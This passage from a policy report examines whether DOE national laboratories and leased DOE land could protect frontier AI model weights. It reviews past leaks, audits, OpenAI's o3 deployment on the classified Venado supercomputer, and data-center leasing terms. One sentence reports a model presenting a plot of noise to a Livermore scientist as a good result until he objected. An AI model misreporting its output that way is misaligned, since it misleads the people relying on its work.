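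Lee pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts. Fox News' *Justice Department Releases Report on Wen Ho Lee Probe* notes that he was never charged with spying and denied giving information to China. The defense's experts argued that much of the material was already public, though Reno and Freeh objected that these experts hadn't examined the tapes. Seven of the ten tapes named in the charges were missing, and Lee admitted just before his plea that he had made copies. The Attorney General's Review Team concluded that the Justice Department had mishandled its part in the investigation and that DOE staff had seriously misinformed the FBI at the start. The case is strong evidence that an insider could copy the weapons codes, but it doesn't show that a foreign state received them.

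In response, the energy secretary ordered the weapons laboratories to make it physically impossible to move classified data to unclassified systems.

### Two hard drives and a flash drive

In 2000 Los Alamos lost two hard drives belonging to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which responds to nuclear accidents and terrorist threats. The drives held technical information on American and Russian nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. They were made for laptops and didn't depend on a network, so isolating the laboratory's computers couldn't have protected them.

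Staff noticed the loss on May 7, when they went to move the team's equipment to a safer vault because a wildfire was approaching. *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says* (Orr, 2000) reports that FBI investigators thought the drives had disappeared around March 28. DOE's rules required a report within eight hours, but the laboratory's director didn't hear about the loss until May 31. According to Route Fifty's *Lawmakers grill Energy officials about missing data* (2000), part of the delay came from the fire, which forced an evacuation the day after the discovery. Staff didn't return until May 22.

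The drives turned up on June 16 behind a photocopier inside X Division's guarded area. Investigators had already searched that room repeatedly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*, and one official suspected that someone had been too frightened to come forward. IT World Canada reported that the FBI never established who was responsible and found no evidence that anyone had compromised the data. The lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring, because someone can copy a drive without leaving a trace on it.

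*Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000) reviewed the incident for the president and recommended dropping DOE's "zero tolerance" policy so that employees could report mistakes without fearing excessive punishment. Similarly, a researcher at an AI developer who copies weights to the wrong place may hide the mistake if admitting it would end their career, and the developer then loses its best chance to limit the damage.

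Los Alamos lost control of classified material again in 2006, after the reforms that followed Lee's case. On October 17, police investigating drugs searched a home near the laboratory and found a flash drive containing classified documents and several hundred printed pages. A former employee of a laboratory subcontractor who lived there had spent months in a secure vault room, scanning old weapons documents into a searchable archive.

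The copying had been easy, according to *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*, a report by DOE's inspector general, Gregory Friedman. The classified computers in the vault had working USB ports seven years after the order to make such transfers physically impossible. Many of the laboratory's other classified work areas, which numbered about 2,700, had open ports too. Staff left the computer racks unlocked so that workers could restart the machines. The employee's job didn't involve printing, but the laboratory gave everyone in the room access to the classified printer, and the room was so noisy that colleagues couldn't hear it running.

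The subcontractor had also brought in three of its own scanners that weren't in the approved security plan. Friedman put most of the blame on the employee, who had ignored training and rules, but he also found that federal officials had not watched the laboratory's classified systems closely enough. Los Alamos said it then secured the open ports, and DOE told every site with a classified system to check its own.

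### Intrusions over the network

The known attacks from outside were less damaging. In April 2011, employees at Oak Ridge received an email about staff benefits that seemed to come from the human resources department. Dozens clicked a link that exploited a flaw in their web browser. The laboratory noticed data leaving its network and disconnected itself from the internet for several days. It said the hackers had taken only a small amount of data and that the affected systems were unclassified.

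The SolarWinds attack of 2020 was much larger. Hackers hid malicious code in routine updates for a popular network management program, and DOE was one of thousands of customers that received them. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. A private security company, FireEye, discovered the attack in December, about nine months after the first infected updates went out. DOE disconnected the vulnerable software and said the code had reached only business networks, not the systems NNSA needs for national security. A presidential order the following May required federal agencies to improve encryption, login security and record-keeping.

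In July 2025, attackers exploited a new flaw in SharePoint, a Microsoft program for sharing documents. Microsoft linked the attacks to Chinese groups and said the state backed two of them. DOE acknowledged that the attackers had reached a very small number of its systems, including some at NNSA. It said the damage was minimal because most of the department used Microsoft's cloud service, which didn't have the flaw.

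DOE and Oak Ridge had an interest in describing these losses as small, and the public can't check most of what they said. The Oak Ridge case is the only one of the three in which a laboratory's own monitoring is known to have detected the thieves, and they had already taken some data by then.

### Criticism and reform, 1999 to 2008

The allegations of Chinese espionage led President Clinton to ask for an outside review in March 1999. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) reported about 90 days later that DOE had "the worst security record on secrecy" its panel had ever encountered. The panel rated the guards, fences and other physical protections highly, and ranked some among the most advanced in the world, but it found lasting weaknesses in vetting staff, protecting information and catching spies. Nextgov's *Report berates DOE lab security* (1999) quotes the panel's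 description of the weapons laboratories' networks as "riddled with vulnerabilities".

None of this was new to DOE. According to Baker and Hamilton, the board drew on about 115 earlier investigations and reports going back to 1979. DOE had had nine energy secretaries in 22 years, and the board thought that officials had learned to defeat reforms by waiting for the next one. It also criticized politicians for exaggerating the harm, and it was not fully convinced by either the most dramatic claims of damage or DOE's reassurances.

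Congress responded by creating NNSA, which began work on March 1, 2000. The Arms Control Association reported that Republicans had wanted a more independent agency and were annoyed when Energy Secretary Bill Richardson gave DOE officials matching jobs at NNSA. When the hard drives went missing that spring, the board's chairman complained that DOE had done little of what the board had recommended, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000).

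Several times in 2003 and 2004, Los Alamos couldn't account for classified disks and drives. Its director halted operations in 2004, and some didn't resume for 10 months. GAO estimated that the shutdown cost as much as $370 million. DOE then invited other organizations to compete for the contract to run the laboratory, which the University of California had held for more than half a century. A new company, in which the university was a partner, took over in June 2006, four months before the police found the flash drive. The scanning project had begun under the university, so the new company inherited at least part of the problem.

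In 2007 the energy secretary ordered Los Alamos to correct specific failings. By the following year the laboratory had more than two dozen projects under way to reduce and consolidate its secret material. It also had fewer vault-type rooms to guard, down from the 139 Friedman counted in 2006 to the 111 GAO counted. But GAO found that the laboratory still kept some classified weapon parts in unapproved containers, and that all the actions the laboratory planned under the order would end in December 2008. In testimony in September 2008, GAO said the laboratory had not proven it could sustain its improvements, because the 2006 breach had come so soon after the 2004 shutdown.

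GAO also examined the unclassified network that year. It found weaknesses in how Los Alamos identified users, encrypted sensitive files and controlled physical access to equipment, according to Nextgov's *Network at Los Alamos vulnerable to attacks* (2008). It was also concerned that many foreign nationals from sensitive countries could use the network.

Security measures of this kind can drive away the people a laboratory needs. Baker and Hamilton thought the worst known result of the hard drive affair was the damage to morale and productivity at Los Alamos. John Hamre, who led a later commission on the subject, warned in *Science and Security at Risk* (Issues in Science and Technology) that DOE's harsh response had endangered the vitality of its best laboratories. AI researchers can easily find work elsewhere, so a developer would have at least as much reason to worry about losing staff.

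### The inspector general's latest audits

The DOE Office of Inspector General tests the department's unclassified systems every year. Its report for fiscal year 2024, *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025), covers 29 locations. DOE had closed only 19 of the 63 recommendations left over from earlier years. The office made 79 new ones, and 120 in total were still open at the end of the year.

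Many of the weaknesses were basic. Nine locations had computers with outdated software or missing security updates. At one, 58 of the 62 workstations tested had serious vulnerabilities because their software was no longer supported. At another, the office rechecked an old problem and found it had grown from about 510 vulnerabilities on 10 servers to 660 on 17. Elsewhere, office machines still had their factory passwords, and anyone on the network could open some folders containing sensitive information.

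The audit results most relevant to model weights concern data theft. Auditors graded six sites from 1 to 5 on their controls against someone copying data out of the network, with 4 or more counting as effective. No site got more than 3, and two got 1. The sites did much better at login security. Five had effective protection against stolen passwords for administrators, and four had it for ordinary users. This suggests that the sites were better at preventing break-ins than at noticing when data was copied out. Two terabytes of weights would take about 44 hours to copy over a 100-megabit connection, long enough for a good monitoring system to raise an alarm. But scientists at the open computing centers routinely transfer files that large, so the copying might not look unusual.

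These figures are hard to apply to any particular supercomputer. The office doesn't name the sites, and the 29 locations include headquarters offices and cleanup sites as well as laboratories. Weak passwords on an old accounting program are little evidence of how secure Frontier is. Still, the findings show that an AI developer shouldn't assume a computer is well secured just because it belongs to DOE.

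The 2026 reports contain less detail. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026) lists 33 findings for fiscal year 2025, 13 of them repeated from earlier years, and makes 73 recommendations. Managers at two locations rejected nine of the recommendations. The totals can't show whether security improved, because they depend on what the office chose to test. The office's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (May 2026) summarizes an audit by the accounting firm KPMG that identified eight areas for improvement and made 11 recommendations, all of which DOE accepted. The audit found, among other things, that DOE had no complete list of its information systems and that some of its contracts and policies were out of date.

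Outdated contracts matter because they set the security rules that laboratory contractors must follow. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) describes contractors that still measured their security against old federal requirements, often because nobody had funded compliance with the new ones. Some sites took instructions from their local DOE office but not from the department's chief information officer, and some resisted headquarters' requests as "unfunded mandates". DOE also lost more than a fifth of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025. A developer that negotiated special protections with headquarters would need to ensure the laboratory had the money and staff to provide them.

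### Isolation and insiders

Advocates of training AI at the laboratories could conclude from this history that hackers got into the ordinary systems but the isolated ones kept them out. If so, remote attacks should occur on unclassified networks, and losses from classified computers should involve someone who was physically there. The known cases fit this pattern, since Lee and the scanning employee both worked inside the laboratory, while the attackers of 2011, 2020 and 2025 came over the internet and are not known to have reached classified systems.

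A skeptic could answer that insiders defeated the isolation and that the worst losses never become public. If so, we would expect classified losses to be discovered late and by luck, and staff to be slow to report them. The Los Alamos cases fit this explanation equally well. The laboratory's own monitoring caught none of them. An office search in another investigation exposed Lee's copying, the hard drives were found to be missing because of a wildfire, and police found the flash drive through a drug case.

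The operator of Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee, was also slow to tell DOE that people had repeatedly brought unauthorized laptops into a restricted area, according to Lobsenz in *DoE IG Reveals Laptop Lapses At Y-12 Plant*. The inspector general found no sign that classified information was lost. The watchdog group POGO made a more serious accusation in *Another Computer Hard Drive is Missing at Los Alamos*, saying that the laboratory had played down the loss of a hard drive by telling headquarters only that some "media" was missing. POGO relied on unnamed sources, so this is weaker evidence than the official reviews.

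Even when a laboratory reports an incident, the public may never learn what happened. In 2008 GAO mentioned 57 recent incidents at Los Alamos in which classified information was or might have been compromised, 37 of them in the most serious category. GAO's summary of the well-known cases since 1999 has only four entries. The public record is therefore very incomplete, although an incident that might have compromised information isn't necessarily a theft.

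Of the skeptic's two insider cases, the one from 2006 is more relevant today. Lee used a system that let users move files between its secure and open sides, and a modern classified network has no such route to the internet. His copying is better evidence of poor separation than of the limits of isolation. In the 2006 case, the computers were in a vault and the employee could still carry the data out. A laboratory can block USB ports and restrict who may copy files, but the public can't tell how consistently the laboratories do this now.

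Both conclusions could be true, since isolation may stop nearly all remote attacks and still leave insiders as a serious threat. The advocate and the skeptic disagree instead about whether a foreign intelligence service has ever secretly entered a laboratory's classified network. The public record can't settle this. The inspector general's yearly evaluations cover unclassified systems, and the office withholds the most sensitive details even of those. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegations of Management Concerns* (2025) contains one of the few recent public findings on the classified side, that secure rooms at DOE headquarters didn't meet intelligence agencies' requirements, but it doesn't cover the laboratories.

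The government also might not announce such an intrusion. In 2008 an infected flash drive carried a foreign intelligence service's malicious code into the US military's classified networks, and the Pentagon didn't confirm this publicly until 2010. Even with access to classified evidence, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded in 1999 that the damage from past espionage was unknown and might be unknowable.

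An AI developer could learn more than the public can about the security of the network where its weights would be stored. If some of its staff had clearances and a need to know, it could ask DOE for the results of recent tests on that network. It could also ask DOE to let its own specialists try to copy a dummy file as large as the weights out of the building.

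## OpenAI's model weights on a classified machine at Los Alamos

In 2025 OpenAI delivered the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos, which runs the model on Venado, a classified supercomputer, for scientists at the three weapons laboratories. This is the closest precedent for training frontier AI in a classified environment, although OpenAI had finished training o3 before delivering it.

### From the agreement to the first users

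OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their agreement on January 30, 2025. OpenAI would work with Microsoft to install o1, or another model in the same series, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025). These reasoning models work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. The laboratories already used OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications, such as designing materials and developing quantum algorithms, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The agreement added a model on an isolated machine, where scientists could use it with secret data.

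Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI was presenting the deal as part of an effort to work with the Trump administration, then ten days old. For the nuclear work, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. A few cleared employees may be enough to install a model and advise its users, but a training run would need far more.

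In May 2025, OpenAI representatives and armed security brought the weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating wrote after visiting the laboratory in January 2026. The weights had to be carried in because the machine has no internet connection and can't download a model. Carrying them by hand also kept them off any network that a hacker might be watching.

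Accounts differ on when Venado moved to its classified network. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of DOE, announced on August 28, 2025, that the machine had moved "earlier this year" and was running OpenAI's models. Los Alamos had described the move as under way in May, but Vox dates it to August. DOE owns the machine, so its account is probably more reliable, and Vox may have used the month of the announcement. Alternatively, the laboratory may have begun the move in May and received approval for weapons work in August.

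If Vox is right, the weights could have spent up to three months on a machine that wasn't yet classified, under weaker protection than the armed delivery suggests. If the machine was already classified when they arrived, any drive that staff connected to it would normally have become classified too, and OpenAI couldn't have taken the drive back.

Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia now share the model, typing questions at their desks much as the public does with ChatGPT. Teresa Robbins, then acting head of the NNSA, said the laboratories were using AI to analyze diagnostic data, plan experiments and improve how their facilities run. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," he said. Grider has an interest in the project's success, and neither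 the laboratory nor OpenAI has published usage figures or measured how much the model speeds up classified research.

The best public description of what such a model can do for a weapons scientist comes from unclassified work. At an OpenAI event in December 2025, Brian Spears, who directs AI at Livermore, showed how he had used a recent model to study how burning nuclear fuel ignites the colder fuel around it. According to OpenAI's transcript, *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs* (2025), he said the work took a few hours instead of months. The model first produced a plot of noise and presented it as a good result until he objected. Spears also said that Livermore was building groups of AI agents to set up simulations, run them and analyze the output, with a person making the decisions.

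Some scientists lost out. According to Vox, Venado's move cut off several research projects that were still running on it.

### Inference for the government

The installation shows that a leading developer will allow its weights into a government enclave if it wants the relationship enough. OpenAI gave up some control in doing so. Venado is on a network with no outside connection, so OpenAI can't watch for misuse or close accounts from its own offices. It has to rely on the agreement, its cleared researchers and the laboratory's supervision.

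Classified work on Venado required a local copy of OpenAI's model weights, but OpenAI could serve the laboratories' less sensitive work more easily through the cloud. Sandia set up its own instance of ChatGPT in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where employees can ask sensitive but unclassified questions, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat*.

However, OpenAI was also running o3 elsewhere for its customers. The guards at Los Alamos didn't protect those copies, and a thief could target them instead. OpenAI was also risking less than it would have with an unreleased model. By the time Los Alamos announced in August that o3 was running there, OpenAI had released the model's successor, GPT-5.

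The work on Venado is inference, and all of it is for the government. Vox puts Venado's speed at about 10 exaflop/s, which must be a peak figure for low-precision arithmetic. If Venado ran the hypothetical trillion-weight model at only 1% of that speed, it would produce about 50,000 tokens a second, enough for a thousand scientists to each receive 50 tokens a second at the same time. Training the same model would occupy all of Venado for about 140 days at peak speed, and probably for more than a year in practice. OpenAI would also have needed its researchers on the system throughout, changing the code and restarting failed runs.

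Los Alamos has trained its own AI models on Venado, but much smaller ones. While the machine was still unclassified, a team there built models to predict how materials crack, using simulations of five materials including steel, shale and a high explosive. The largest had 3 billion weights, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, about a three-hundredth of the hypothetical model's size. Other laboratory models typically had fewer than a million, so this was a big step for the scientists involved, but it is little evidence of whether Venado could support frontier training.

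The model and the conversations scientists have with it also need different protection. Vox reported that the chatbot has access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear data. Inference doesn't change the weights, so a document that a physicist gives o3 doesn't become part of the model. Someone who stole only the weights would get OpenAI's trade secret but no warhead designs. If the laboratories trained o3 further on classified data, the new version would have to stay classified, so OpenAI couldn't sell it or take it back.

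### What OpenAI and the laboratories haven't disclosed

OpenAI calls the arrangement an agreement and Los Alamos calls it a partnership, but neither has said publicly whether it is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a license or something else, or whether the government pays. The type of contract affects who owns what. Under a CRADA, for example, the government's rights in joint work could extend to an improved version of o3. The public doesn't know whether the laboratories are allowed to make one.

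It's also unclear who can copy the weights. The laboratory could limit copying to a few administrators, an ordinary precaution on a classified machine. But the employee who took classified documents from Los Alamos in 2006 had physical access to a vault and a working USB port, so an AI developer would want to know exactly who could copy its weights and through which ports. OpenAI hasn't said whether it has the right to inspect the system or to be told about a breach.

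Keeping the model on Venado up to date is a practical problem because OpenAI replaces its models every few months. At the December 2025 event, Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science program, listed GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 as successors to o3. Spears and his colleagues could use new models on the unclassified side as OpenAI released them, but a new model for Venado would presumably need another physical delivery and security check.

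There seems to be no public record of a newer model on Venado. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (December 2025) mentioned "advanced reasoning models" on the machine but named none, and Vox named only o3 in April 2026. In July 2026, the NNSA described the laboratory's next two machines without saying which companies' models they would run. The laboratory may have installed a newer model without announcing it. If it hasn't, the scientists doing the most secret work are using a model well behind the one OpenAI offers the public.

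Los Alamos will eventually retire o3 or Venado itself. It might have to destroy the storage to be sure the weights are gone, or it might want to keep the old model so that later scientists can check work done with it. OpenAI would presumably prefer that every copy be destroyed, but neither side has said what the agreement requires.

### The Genesis Mission agreements

OpenAI's deal came before the Genesis Mission, which has since brought many more companies to the laboratories. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). Vox put DOE's initial program at $320 million. By July 2026 the government had announced more than $5 billion for the mission, and more than 15 agencies were contributing, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*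 (2026). The agencies will share a platform that DOE is building to connect researchers with data, computers and AI tools.

In December 2025, DOE announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). Such a memorandum commits a company to very little. OpenAI described its own as a framework for sharing information and coordinating work, and left specific projects to later agreements. Some signatories already had projects at the laboratories, while others had only told DOE that they were interested.

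The companies began to put figures on their contributions in July 2026, when the Department of Energy (2026) reported more than $800 million in commitments. These included computing time, access to AI models, cloud services, scientific expertise and some direct funding. They came through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which DOE set up in February to organize work with outside partners. DOE counted 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies in the consortium, while Burt counted 157 private companies the same month, so the two probably used different definitions of membership.

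Eleven partners had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits by October 8, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight, including Anthropic and Google, therefore account for about $700 million. This total may overlap with July's, so adding the two could count some pledges twice.

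The headline figure also probably overstates what the companies are giving up. Credits let researchers use a company's service for free, and the company can value them at its normal selling price even if providing the service costs much less. Unused credits cost the company almost nothing. Google's July contribution, for example, was $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, which a laboratory can't spend on staff or on another company's chips.

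Normally, a government agency decides what it needs, companies compete to supply it, and the winner gets paid. Under the Genesis Mission, companies contribute first and hope to earn money later, according to Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the consultancy Thoughtworks, interviewed in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026). He expected that after the initial investment "the revenue will flow". This was his own view, and his comments don't suggest that the government has guaranteed anyone a later contract.

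Still, companies have reasons to expect some return. DOE required large teams applying for a $293 million funding program to include a private partner, and encouraged small teams to do so. Wilkinson reported that companies were in more of the first 278 team awards than any other kind of organization. Free credits also get scientists used to a product, and Grider's comment about dependence suggests this can happen quickly. The laboratories are already Nvidia customers, since both of the new machines at Los Alamos will use its processors.

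### Who supplies whom

In nearly all of these agreements, the companies supply models and computing to the laboratories. The proposals for frontier training would reverse this, and a laboratory would provide a secure place for a company to build its own product. No public agreement under the Genesis Mission appears to include such an arrangement. In late 2025, DOE asked companies for ideas on "Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models", so joint training may come later, but a joint scientific model would differ from a company's flagship model.

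The pledges make it harder to argue that developers need the laboratories' computers, because a company that donates computing time to a laboratory probably has somewhere else to train. Some people at the laboratories say that industry is ahead. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox that in AI "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here". Spears, who was also the Genesis Mission's technical director, wanted the companies to keep developing more capable models and the government to have supercomputers, experiments and factories ready to use them.

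In return, the laboratories help the companies test their models. At a joint event, more than 1,000 scientists from nine laboratories tested AI models on problems from their own fields, and their feedback was meant to help developers improve later systems. Los Alamos has also worked with OpenAI to assess whether OpenAI's models could help someone create a biological weapon. Few AI companies could do that work alone, because it requires specialized laboratories and people who understand the threat.

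Data may be worth more to the companies than either. At the December event, Weil argued that developers should feed much of the laboratories' unclassified data into frontier models. Spears said DOE might set aside 10% of the time at its research facilities to produce data for AI. If the companies trained on that data in their own data centers, the laboratories would contribute to frontier training without hosting it or protecting the weights. OpenAI does lease land at a DOE site in Ohio, but it has to supply the computers itself.

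## Leasing Energy Department land for private AI data centers

SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese group SoftBank, plans to build a huge data center campus at a DOE site near Piketon, Ohio. OpenAI would rent most of the space from SB Energy rather than from DOE, whose role is to supply the land. DOE has sought similar deals at four other sites. Under its published terms, a company that builds there gets very little of the security that protects a national laboratory.

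### Landlord, developer and tenant

In the Ohio plan, DOE leases land to a developer, which raises the money, builds the data center, arranges the electricity and runs the site. An AI company rents the finished buildings from the developer and trains or runs its models there. The company could also act as its own developer and deal with DOE directly.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which offered land at Oak Ridge, gives the fullest public account of DOE's terms. The lease covers only the land, as is. The developer pays for clearing the ground, permits, taxes, insurance and utilities, and must show before signing that it has or will have the money for the whole project. DOE doesn't promise to buy any computing or electricity. When the lease ends, the developer must demolish its buildings and restore the land, unless the government chooses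 to keep the buildings, which it can do without paying for them.

The project must be viable without government money, except that the developer can apply to DOE's loan program, which may lend up to 80% of an energy project's eligible costs. DOE must approve any sublease, which probably gives it a say over which AI company moves in.

DOE can lease the land under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The usual federal purchasing rules don't apply because DOE is leasing out property rather than buying. At Paducah, in Kentucky, it can also lease under a law on unneeded property at facilities it is closing, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*.

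### How DOE chose the sites

President Biden began the effort with Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), required the energy and defense secretaries each to find at least three sites, if possible, where companies could build frontier AI data centers. The secretaries were to choose the companies by the end of June 2025, and the target was for the data centers to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

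The Trump administration kept the plan to lease DOE land and the 2027 date. On April 3, 2025, DOE named 16 candidate sites and asked industry how to develop them (*DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country*, 2025). On July 24, Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. President Trump revoked Biden's order that month through *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*.

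DOE issued a solicitation for Idaho on September 8, two more for Oak Ridge and Savannah River on September 30, and one for Paducah a month later. In all four, DOE preferred projects that would bring new power generation, especially nuclear or geothermal. None of the four covered Portsmouth, the Ohio site, where SB Energy announced its plans in March 2026.

| Site | What is there now | Planned data center | Status in late 2026 |
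|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Former uranium enrichment plant | SB Energy, 10 gigawatts, of which OpenAI would lease about 8 | First 800 megawatts due in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Former uranium enrichment plant | Brookfield, 1.8 gigawatts | Completion due in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Working nuclear site with a national laboratory | Amentum, 1 gigawatt | NNSA is negotiating a lease |
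| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Working laboratory, and a former enrichment plant a few miles away | None | DOE is turning proposals down for now |
| Idaho | Working laboratory | None announced | No public selection |

None of these projects looks likely to meet the 2027 target. The two furthest along are at old enrichment plants, which have no national laboratory.

### Portsmouth and Paducah

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would lease about 8 gigawatts at Portsmouth for 20 years, roughly 270 times the power El Capitan uses. SB Energy will own and operate the campus, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). Construction should continue through 2032. The existing grid will supply most of the power for the first 800 megawatts, and SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on gas-fired plants for the rest.

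Some of the campus may not be on federal land. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, examined SB Energy's permit applications to Ohio's environmental agency, which cover a little over 1,000 acres of private land around the old plant, with space for several data centers and power plants. SB Energy had secured options to buy the land and planned to start building in October 2026. It was unclear whether OpenAI's first buildings would be on the federal site, where the cleanup of radioactive and other contamination continues. The cleanup may be one reason to start on the private land, although SB Energy isn't reported to have said so.

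At Paducah, DOE chose the investment company Brookfield to develop and operate the data centers, and NextEra Energy to build 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and names no AI company as a tenant. Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the power agreement.

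DOE describes the Paducah project as part of a plan to transform "former DOE sites". The Paducah plant enriched uranium from the early 1950s until 2013, and DOE now mainly does cleanup there. Some sensitive work continues at such sites, including Centrus's uranium enrichment at Portsmouth. But a data center at either site would not be near a laboratory with weapons scientists, classified supercomputers and a counterintelligence office.

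### Savannah River, Oak Ridge and Idaho

The Savannah River project would put a data center on a working nuclear site, which the government built in the 1950s to make plutonium and tritium for weapons. The site covers 310 square miles, is used today to manage nuclear waste and materials, and houses Savannah River National Laboratory, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). NNSA expected to lease 250 to 450 acres.

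In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) chose Amentum, an engineering company with a long history of government work, to negotiate a lease in phases. Amentum would build the data center and about 2 gigawatts of generation, starting with natural gas and moving to nuclear power. DC BLOX, a data center company, is its partner for the digital side. The choice wasn't a final award, and the project still needed permits and "safety and security evaluations", according to NNSA's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026). NNSA did not name a company that would train models there.

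Oak Ridge would have been the best test of whether being near a laboratory helps an AI developer. DOE offered 95 acres immediately west of the laboratory and up to 150 more at the former K-25 enrichment plant. Developers sent in proposals before the December 2025 deadline, but Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* reported in August 2026 that DOE is turning them down for now. A DOE spokesman said the department would concentrate on completing and signing the leases for Portsmouth and Paducah. He gave no other reason and didn't rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

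His statement also suggests that DOE hadn't finished either lease by late August, even though OpenAI had already agreed to rent most of the Portsmouth campus.

Idaho had by far the most land. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) listed 44,000 acres there, and a later industry briefing raised the figure to about 100,000. The 44,000 acres seem to be the part that DOE considered ready for quick development. DOE planned to choose projects by December 19, 2025, and to keep accepting applications after the first deadline. It appears not to have publicly announced a winner, which could mean it is still negotiating or has shifted its attention elsewhere, as it did at Oak Ridge.

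### The security terms that the 2025 revocation removed

Biden's order came closest to making security a condition of building on federal land. It told DOE to ask every applicant how it would protect the site, including who and what could enter, and to consider the answers when choosing a winner. The order called these protections "lab-security measures", but it defined them as protections for a data center, so the phrase has nothing to do with the national laboratories. The secretaries were then to write several conditions into each lease:

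- The company would follow federal standards for physical, computer and supply-chain security, and these standards would explicitly cover model weights.
- It would sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to assess models on the site for national security risks.
- It would report its investors and limit the role of any that the secretaries objected to on security grounds.
- It would give the government access to the models for national security work, on terms at least as good as the market's.

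The order left the Commerce Department to identify the security standards, so nobody could tell in January how strict they would be. It also let the secretaries leave out conditions that they thought didn't serve national security or the public interest. Even at their strictest, the conditions would have made the company protect its own data center, without giving it a laboratory's guards or networks.

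Trump revoked the order before DOE had issued any of its four solicitations. The Oak Ridge solicitation shows how much of the original plan survived. Its general lease requirements don't mention model weights or set a standard for computer security. One clause makes development and construction "subject to DOE security requirements" but doesn't specify them. DOE planned to judge proposals mainly on what the government would earn and on the developer's finances. Security was not one of the five selection factors, though a developer might describe it in the project plan, which was one of the two factors that counted least.

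The limits on foreign involvement remain, and in one respect they are stricter than Biden's. Only American companies under majority American ownership and control could apply. A developer must disclose its foreign connections and report any change within 15 business days. DOE reviews the project throughout the lease and can demand that a person or company leave it. DOE can end the lease if it finds a serious risk that the developer can't reduce.

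The two documents also differ on the data centers' purpose. Biden's order asked applicants to describe the frontier training they would do. The Oak Ridge solicitation accepts "training and/or inference" and is meant to meet commercial demand, so it allows for a data center that never trains a frontier model.

### What a tenant gets besides land

Leasing land at Oak Ridge would not give a tenant the protection of the laboratory's guards. According to the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE), neither tract has security protocols or access restrictions of its own. The 95 acres beside the laboratory are outside its fence, on both sides of a state highway, and the developer would have to build a fence if DOE thought one necessary. Some of the land to the west has patrol roads and restricted access, so guards might pass nearby, but the lease requirements don't make them responsible for the data center.

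The K-25 tract is even less like a secure laboratory. It is in an industrial park, shares roads with its neighbors and adjoins a museum that receives visitors every day. More than half of it belongs to a national historical park that is partly meant to show how large the demolished plant was. DOE therefore presumed that a new building there would have to convey the plant's size and "be constructed to draw attention", which few developers would want for a building that held their most valuable secrets.

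A tenant also wouldn't get a secure network, and might have trouble getting even an ordinary one. At Idaho, DOE told developers that it would not provide a fiber connection or share its internal power lines or water rights, according to another law firm's account, Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. At Oak Ridge, the developer would arrange communications with outside providers and couldn't connect to DOE's own utilities without written permission. The solicitation advertises the region's fast fiber links, but their speed wouldn't protect a tenant from hackers.

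The Oak Ridge lease requirements don't include security clearances for the tenant's staff or provide for help from the laboratory's cleared employees. If none of the tenant's staff had a clearance, the government would have trouble giving them specific warnings about a foreign intelligence service, because such warnings would often be classified.

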